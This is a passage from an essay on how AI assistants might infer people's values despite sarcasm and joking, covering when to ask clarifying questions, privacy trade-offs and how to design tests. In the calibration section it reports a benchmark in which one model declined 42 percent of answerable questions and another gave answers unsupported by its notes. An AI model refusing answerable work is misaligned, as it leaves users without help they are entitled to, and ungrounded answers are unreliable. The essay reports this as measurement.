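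Discarding all of a person's data makes even less sense when the learner works for that person. Someone who jokes all day still has values, and the learner can't replace her with a more serious user. It could instead use her record to estimate how likely she is to be joking in a given situation, as P(f|c) requires.

### When should the learner ask?

The learner can also ask the person what she meant. A question is worthwhile only if the answer could change what the learner does and a wrong guess would be expensive. For a request that may be a joke, assuming that the person answers truthfully, the rule is:

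ask if the smaller of p × J and (1 − p) × S is greater than k

Here p is the probability that she is joking or venting, J is the loss from acting on a request she didn't mean, S is the loss from ignoring one she did mean, and k is the loss from asking the question.

Suppose the nurse comes home and tells her assistant to e-mail her resignation to the hospital. The assistant thinks there is a 90 percent chance that she is venting. On an invented scale, sending a letter she didn't mean is a loss of 100, ignoring a sincere request is a loss of 5 because she can easily repeat it, and asking her is a loss of 1. Sending the letter has an expected loss of 90 and waiting has an expected loss of 0.5, so the assistant should wait without asking. But if she has to resign tonight to accept another job, ignoring a sincere request might be a loss of 50. Waiting then has an expected loss of 5, so the assistant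 should ask.

OpenAI's rule on clarifying questions, quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), reflects a similar trade-off. Under the rule, the model should avoid wasting a user's time on trivial questions, but also avoid mistakes that are hard to reverse, such as sending a text meant for a spouse to an ex. In most cases, it should make a reasonable attempt and state its assumptions.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that calculates whether to ask the user a clarifying question. A language model generates several guesses about what the user wants and rates how well each fits the conversation. It then generates possible answers to a question and estimates how much they would improve the result. The assistant asks the question only if the estimated improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

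They tested it in a simulated kitchen, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. After seeing examples of other users, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences. A system trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Models that reasoned for longer before answering tended to ask fewer questions and didn't learn to ask better ones. But language models played the users, who were sincere and answered whatever the assistant asked. The researchers say testing with real users is an important next step.

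Real users may answer a question about a joke with another joke. If the assistant asks the nurse whether she really loves double shifts, she may say, "Oh, I live for them." A question can also ruin what the person was doing. If a robot asks the mother in front of her son whether she is losing on purpose, it will get its answer, but the boy will no longer believe he won. The robot should wait until he has gone to bed, or not ask.

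### Interruptions, corrections and privacy

Even useful questions take up a user's time. *LHAW* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told an AI agent that its user was waiting to answer questions, was available but working on something else, or was very busy. The busier the user was said to be, the more the agent gained from each question it asked, which suggests it could save its questions for when they mattered. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) proposes training assistants to stay within the amount of effort users choose to put in. That seems fair, since people differ in how much they mind explaining themselves.

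*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) points out that when one person has several assistants, each question delays the others. An agent can avoid some questions by searching the person's e-mails, calendar or notes, and it can withdraw a question if it finds the answer first. In simulations, the paper's method for coordinating these decisions cut total costs by 18 to 31 percent on average compared with three common rules. The researchers assume that both the search and the person's answer are always correct. That is reasonable for a delivery date, but a search for what the nurse thinks of double shifts may turn up more sarcastic e-mails, which the agent could also misread.

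Letting people correct mistakes afterward can take less effort than asking them first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers, and the combined number of questions and corrections also fell. This works if the user notices the mistake and can still undo it. The nurse would notice if her assistant recommended a book about the joy of overtime, but she may never see the stored note "enjoys double shifts." An assistant could show her such notes, the remark each one came from, and whether it took that remark as a joke.

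Corrections can be insincere too, as when someone passes off a failed remark as a joke. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when a system combines many people's feedback, individuals may gain by misreporting their preferences.

Searching records instead of asking saves time but reduces privacy. In the chess example, the learner's estimate fell from 45 percent to 2 percent because it knew that the opponent was a child. To know that, it needs a camera in the room, access to the family calendar or some other source of information about the boy. It would learn more by comparing how his mother plays against him and against her brother, but it would then have to watch her brother too. People who vent to a sister or joke with a friend haven't agreed to let an assistant study those relationships to interpret what they say.

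A designer can reduce this drawback by having the learner keep only its conclusion, such as "casual game with a child", and delete the recording. But then nobody can check the conclusion against what happened. The designer could also let the learner remain unsure about the mother's chess, which would do little harm if the learner only has to suggest a game for Saturday.

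## How could one test whether a learner gets this right?

A designer who gives a learner frames, or a rule for when to ask questions, needs to know whether these additions help it learn what people value. No published study appears to have tested a value learner directly on ironic, playful or performative conduct. *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of indirect and playful Chinese online comments, notes that sarcasm datasets mostly test whether a program labels a text correctly. Its benchmark tests whether a program's interpretation of a comment is coherent. This is closer to testing value learning, but a coherent interpretation may still leave out what the commenter values.

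The closest existing test may be Tao and colleagues' memory benchmark. Its annotation rules forbid recording jokes, venting or sarcasm as facts about the user, so a model should lose marks if it stores "enjoys double shifts" from a sarcastic remark. But the main results don't count these mistakes separately, and the benchmark scores notes and answers rather than an estimate of the user's values.

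Researchers have already built most of the parts of a better test, though for other purposes. Nobody has run the combined test proposed here.

### Assigning values and frames

The simplest way to know what somebody values is to tell them what to value, as Lin and colleagues did in their flight-booking game. Nothing in that game called for joking, so a test of non-literal behavior would also have to tell participants whether to act sincerely, ironically, playfully or for show.

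In one possible test, each participant plans a holiday with a friend while the learner listens. Beforehand, the participant gets two cards. One lists preferences, such as a strong dislike of long drives and a mild liking for museums. The other tells the participant to be serious, to joke around or to play a spoiled film star. The learner sees neither card and must afterward choose holidays for the participant. If a participant playing the film star demands a helicopter, the experimenters know from the cards that the participant doesn't want one.

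Experimenters could pay the jokers for making their friend laugh, whatever the learner concludes. If the jokers were paid for being clear, as in the flight game, they would make their jokes obvious.

Giving participants their goals on a card leaves out much of what makes the problem hard. Someone who has just read that she dislikes long drives hasn't just sat through one, so her complaints may be tidier than real ones. People told to joke may also choose the most recognizable kind of joke, whereas friends often make dry remarks that outsiders miss. The card also decides in advance whether a remark is sincere, so it can't reproduce the case of the nurse who said she was quitting and never decided whether she meant it.

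*Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* describes a way to collect more natural remarks. Groups of 60 and 128 people imagined situations with a friend or colleague, typed whatever they would say, and only afterward rated how sarcastic each reply had been. In one situation, a friend called Steve gives them a watering can for their birthday although they own no plants. The writers rated 31 percent of their replies as sarcastic, although nobody had asked for sarcasm. That is above the 8 to 12 percent that earlier work considers normal, and the researchers had designed many of the situations to provoke sarcasm. They also had no record of what the writers valued. A test could use assigned goals where it needs exact numbers, and free conversation to check that the results also hold for people who aren't reading from cards.

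### Asking people what they endorse

When people talk about their real lives, experimenters have to ask them whether the learner got their values right. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tried this with 20 people who had texted a chatbot for a month. A language model estimated their values from the conversations, and the participants then judged the results in two-hour interviews. The estimates agreed moderately with a standard questionnaire on 19 values, but exaggerated how much people cared about self-direction and understated how much they cared about tradition. Participants also objected that the model relied too heavily on whatever they happened to say. Even so, 13 of the 20 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values.

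People can be impressed by estimates that are only moderately accurate, and Yun and colleagues warn that people may trust a system's explanations more than they should. Testers should therefore ask people about an inference before showing them the reasons for it, and should mix in false inferences, including the opposite of what the learner concluded. If the nurse agrees both that she values a predictable schedule and that she values an unpredictable one, her agreement is little evidence that either inference is correct.

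The wording of the question matters too. Participants in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) rated separately whether an inference about them was accurate, whether it represented something meaningful, and whether they were comfortable with the system having made it. A test of a value learner would also have to ask whether people endorse what was inferred. A procrastinator may agree that "puts off difficult work" is accurate, but she doesn't want an assistant to help her put it off. Experimenters could ask whether she would want an assistant to act on the inference, and ask again a few weeks later when her mood has changed.

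People's later behavior is a useful check on what they say. If a man jokes all month about hating his choir, experimenters can find out whether he still turns up to rehearsals.

### Same words, opposite values

If every remark in a test were ironic, a learner could get a perfect score by reversing the literal meaning of each one, so the test needs pairs in which the same words mean opposite things. The table shows four remarks people might make in a blizzard and how three crude strategies would do on them.

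| Remark | Frame | Speaker's real view | Take it literally | Reverse it | Assume everyone dislikes snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lovely weather" | Ironic | Dislikes snow | Wrong | Right | Right |
| "Lovely weather" | Sincere | Likes snow | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| "Terrible weather" | Ironic | Likes snow | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| "Terrible weather" | Sincere | Dislikes snow | Right | Wrong | Right |

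Each strategy gets two of the four right, which is no better than guessing. To do better, a learner has to combine the words with clues to the frame, such as the speaker's tone and who is listening.

Du, He and Chu (2024), in *Cross-cultural nuances in sarcasm comprehension*, used a similar design with human readers. In one of their 48 items, Aimee notices that Abi's drawing isn't very good and texts her, "Great drawing." Changing the first sentence can make the same message sincere. Other items use criticism as praise, as when someone tells a friend who has just won a tournament that he is hopeless at basketball. This design works well for studying how readers interpret a message, but it would make a test of value inference too easy. The first sentence already reveals what Aimee thinks of the drawing, so the learner could ignore her message.

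A test could also use pairs of statements that have the same meaning but different wording. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) describes iSarcasmEval, which covers Arabic as well as English. Like *iSarcasm*, it pairs sarcastic tweets with their writers' own literal versions. A learner should come to much the same conclusion about a traveler from "I love waiting two hours for a train" as from her literal version of it.

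The test also needs odd behavior that is sincere, because otherwise a learner could pass by treating everything odd as a joke. *Pragmatics as Metacognitive Control* discusses two studies that allowed a similar shortcut, in which autistic participants successfully chose between a literal and an ironic interpretation. The ironic remarks clashed with the story and had a distinctive intonation, so participants could choose correctly by rejecting the literal meaning, without working out what the speaker intended. According to *No one-to-one mapping between typologies of pragmatic relations and models of pragmatic processing*, autistic people perform at chance when tone gives no such clue and they have to consider the speaker's perspective.

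A chess test could therefore include a mother who leaves her queen hanging because she is tired and hasn't noticed the bishop. Her moves would be identical to those of the mother who is losing on purpose. The learner would have to distinguish them using evidence other than the moves, or report that it can't tell.

Experimenters should also run the learner without showing it anything the person said or did. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) did this with 1,000 questions about users' preferences, and all four models it tested answered fewer than 3 percent correctly. The preferences that went against stereotypes about the user were the hardest to guess. If a value learner did well without any evidence, the test would mostly measure how typical the participants were.

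### When a correct label leads to the wrong value

Suppose the hospital calls the nurse in for a double shift with an hour's notice, and she says, "I just love double shifts." In this invented example, she gains 5 from the extra pay, loses 2 from the long hours, and loses another 4 if she gets no notice:

value of a double shift with notice = 5 − 2 = 3

value of a double shift without notice = 5 − 2 − 4 = −1

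Next month the hospital offers her six double shifts, four of them with notice. The best plan is to take those four, for a total of 12. One assistant correctly labels her remark as sarcastic, concludes that she dislikes double shifts, and declines all six, so its regret is 12. Another assistant misses the sarcasm and accepts all six. She gains 12 from the four shifts with notice and loses a total of 2 on the other two, so this assistant's regret is 2.

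The assistant that missed the sarcasm was lucky, because if all six shifts had come without notice, its regret would have been 6 and the other assistant's zero. A test should therefore measure regret across many new situations, including some unlike the one in which the person spoke. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 new sets of flights, but counted only how often their learner picked the best flight. Regret also depends on how much worse the chosen flight is, so picking one that is almost as good as the best adds little. Average regret can hide a rare disaster, so testers should also report the worst cases separately.

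### Calibration and questions

A learner's confidence also matters, because it affects when the learner acts and when it asks. A learner is well calibrated if, among the remarks it considers 80 percent likely to be jokes, about 80 percent are jokes. But calibration alone is easy to achieve. If one remark in ten is sarcastic, a learner that gives every remark a 10 percent chance of being sarcastic is perfectly calibrated, even though it can't tell which remarks are sarcastic.

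The Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts, exposes this. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be true, counting sarcasm as 1 and sincerity as 0, and lower is better:

always says 10 percent: 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09

says 90 percent for sarcastic remarks and 5 percent for sincere ones: 0.1 × 0.1² + 0.9 × 0.05² ≈ 0.003

Experimenters should also check calibration separately for each frame and group of speakers. A learner that underestimates how often teenagers are sincere and overestimates it for older people could look well calibrated overall, because the errors can cancel out.

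A cautious learner can avoid mistakes by doing nothing, so the test must also count unnecessary caution. In Tao and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the most accurate notes of the 20 models, but when working from its own notes it declined to answer 42 percent of the questions, all of which had answers. Counting correct answers is also not enough, because a quarter of those from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, had no support in the notes it had been given.

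Every question in that benchmark has an answer, so it can penalize a model for staying silent but can't reward it for being right to do so. A test for value learners should include remarks that fit two frames equally well, where the learner ought to ask or wait. One way to score this is to add the cost of questions to the regret:

total loss = regret + k × number of questions

If each question adds a loss of k = 1, an assistant that asks the nurse about each of the six shifts has a total loss of 6. An assistant that asks once whether notice makes a difference, and then accepts only the shifts with notice, has a total loss of 1. The formula therefore rewards good questions, while simply counting questions would give the best score to an assistant that never asks any.

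### When sincere threats are rare

Labeling accuracy is especially misleading when one kind of message is much rarer than the other. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000,000 violent-sounding messages are sincere, and that a detector is right 99 percent of the time on each kind. These figures are illustrative. The detector flags:

sincere messages: 0.99 × 100 = 99

harmless messages: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

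Only about 1 percent of the flagged messages are sincere. On a test with equal numbers of sincere and harmless messages, 99 percent of the same detector's flags would be correct. Such a benchmark is useful for comparing detectors, but experimenters have to recalculate the results with realistic proportions before anyone relies on a flag.

Whether 1 percent is good enough depends on how flagged messages are handled. With 101 harmless messages flagged for every sincere threat, responding to every flag makes sense only if missing a sincere threat is more than 101 times as bad as responding to a harmless message. That condition is easy to accept if the response is a few minutes of a reviewer's time. Sending armed police to 101 harmless people for every sincere threat is much harder to defend.

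A reviewer can improve these odds a good deal. If the reviewer is also right 99 percent of the time on each kind of message, and makes mistakes independently of the software, about 98 sincere and 100 harmless messages will remain. But the reviewer may well misread the same deadpan jokes that the software misclassifies, and then more harmless messages would remain.

A small test can't rule out a damaging number of false alarms. If a detector flags none of 1,000 harmless messages, its actual false alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3 percent, by a common statistical rule of thumb. At that rate, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms in a million harmless messages. Experimenters therefore need a very large collection of harmless messages, particularly ones that sound dangerous.

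### Readers and speakers of different kinds

A learner that does well with one group of people may do badly with another. Oprea and Magdy's tweets suggest how age and language might matter. When young British women's peers called one of their tweets sarcastic, they were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for British women over 45 and 49 percent for young women who were fluent non-native English speakers. The difference came from false alarms, in which readers called a tweet sarcastic when it wasn't. With tweets by young American men, non-native speakers again raised more false alarms, but older American men did no worse than younger ones. A learner shouldn't assume that an age gap in one group exists in another, especially when the samples are this small.

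Age may also affect how often people are sarcastic. In *Sarcasm use in Turkish*, a survey of 329 Turkish speakers, younger respondents tended to report using more sarcasm. These are self-reports from people of high socioeconomic status, so they are only a rough guide to how often a learner should expect sarcasm from other people.

Evidence about culture is harder to interpret. Du and colleagues compared how sarcastic 48 Chinese students and 48 Americans found comments, on a scale from 1 to 8 (most sarcastic). The Chinese students averaged about 4.6 and the Americans about 4.9. The difference is small, and the Chinese students appear to have read the comments in their second language, so it may have little to do with culture. People who placed more value on clear rules and instructions tended to give lower scores, particularly in the Chinese group, so a learner might gain more from knowing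 the person than from knowing their nationality.

Ironic praise may be especially hard for second-language readers. *The Effect of Emojis on L2 Irony Processing for Chinese EFL Learners* explains that it is less common than ironic criticism and easy to mistake for rudeness. A learner that made this mistake would think the basketball champion's friend despised him. These studies are about readers, but a value learner will also have to interpret people who write in a second language. Their irony may lack the usual signs, or their blunt sentences may sound sarcastic when they aren't. Test designers should include such writers and ask them what they meant.

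Studies of how well autistic people understand irony have mixed results. In *The atypical pattern of irony comprehension in autistic children* (2022), 26 autistic children understood ironic criticisms and compliments less well than children of the same age and younger children with similar language skills. *An Eye Tracker Study on the Understanding of Implicitness in French Elementary School Children* describes an experiment in which 20 autistic adults understood written irony about as well as 20 other adults but spent more time rereading. Evidence on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) comes mostly from children, as *Irony Processing in Adults with ADHD* notes, so it may not apply to adults either.

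These studies treat the non-autistic interpretation as the standard. The University of Edinburgh's *Study sheds light on how autistic people communicate* (2025) reports research finding that autistic and non-autistic people communicate differently but equally successfully. A learner trained only on non-autistic speakers might mistake an autistic person's flat tone for deadpan humor. To detect this error, experimenters would need to include autistic speakers in the test and have them label what they meant by their own remarks.

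*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a collection of 18,778 short exchanges in nine languages, which 506 people labeled for irony. The collection includes each person's labels, age, gender, nationality and other details, so researchers can compare groups of readers. They could use it to test whose interpretations a learner tends to copy, but not to determine which readers understood the author.

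### Testing on data from a new source

Sarcasm detectors often do much worse on texts from a new source. *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* trained three small language models on several collections of text and tested each model on the others. It used F-scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine how much of the sarcasm a detector finds with how often its flags are right. One of them, RoBERTa, scored 0.80 on debate posts after training on other posts from that collection, but between 0.39 and 0.54 on television dialogue, tweets, and replies to friends and colleagues in imagined situations. Sarcasm in the debates was often angry, while the imagined friends mostly teased each other. Models trained on the replies to friends and colleagues usually transferred best, but they scored no higher than 0.59 on the other collections.

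In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) found a smaller drop. A detector trained on debate posts scored 0.79 on similar posts and 0.64 on tweets. Much of that drop probably reflects how hard the tweets were, because a detector trained on tweets scored only 0.69 on other tweets. Both studies used small models, and larger ones may transfer better. The variety of English can also matter. *Nek Minit* (2025) tested two open models on Australian and Indian English and supports earlier findings that language models do worse on varieties other than standard American English.

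Haroon's work on fake news shows how a detector can succeed for the wrong reason. In one collection of Urdu articles, the fake ones averaged 117 words and the real ones 35. A detector trained on them did well on other articles from that collection, but it labeled 99.7 percent of a second collection as fake when only half were. The real and fake articles in the second collection were both long, and Haroon attributes the failure to length. However, the detector did almost as well on the first collection when every article was cut to 50 words, so it must have been able to use other clues too.

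A test of a value learner could have the same flaw if, for example, the jokes were usually shorter than the sincere remarks. Experimenters should match the two for length and vocabulary, and keep whole groups of people out of the training data. If they train a learner on banter from twenty families, they should test it on a different family, including a grandmother who means it when she tells the robot to stay out of her bedroom.
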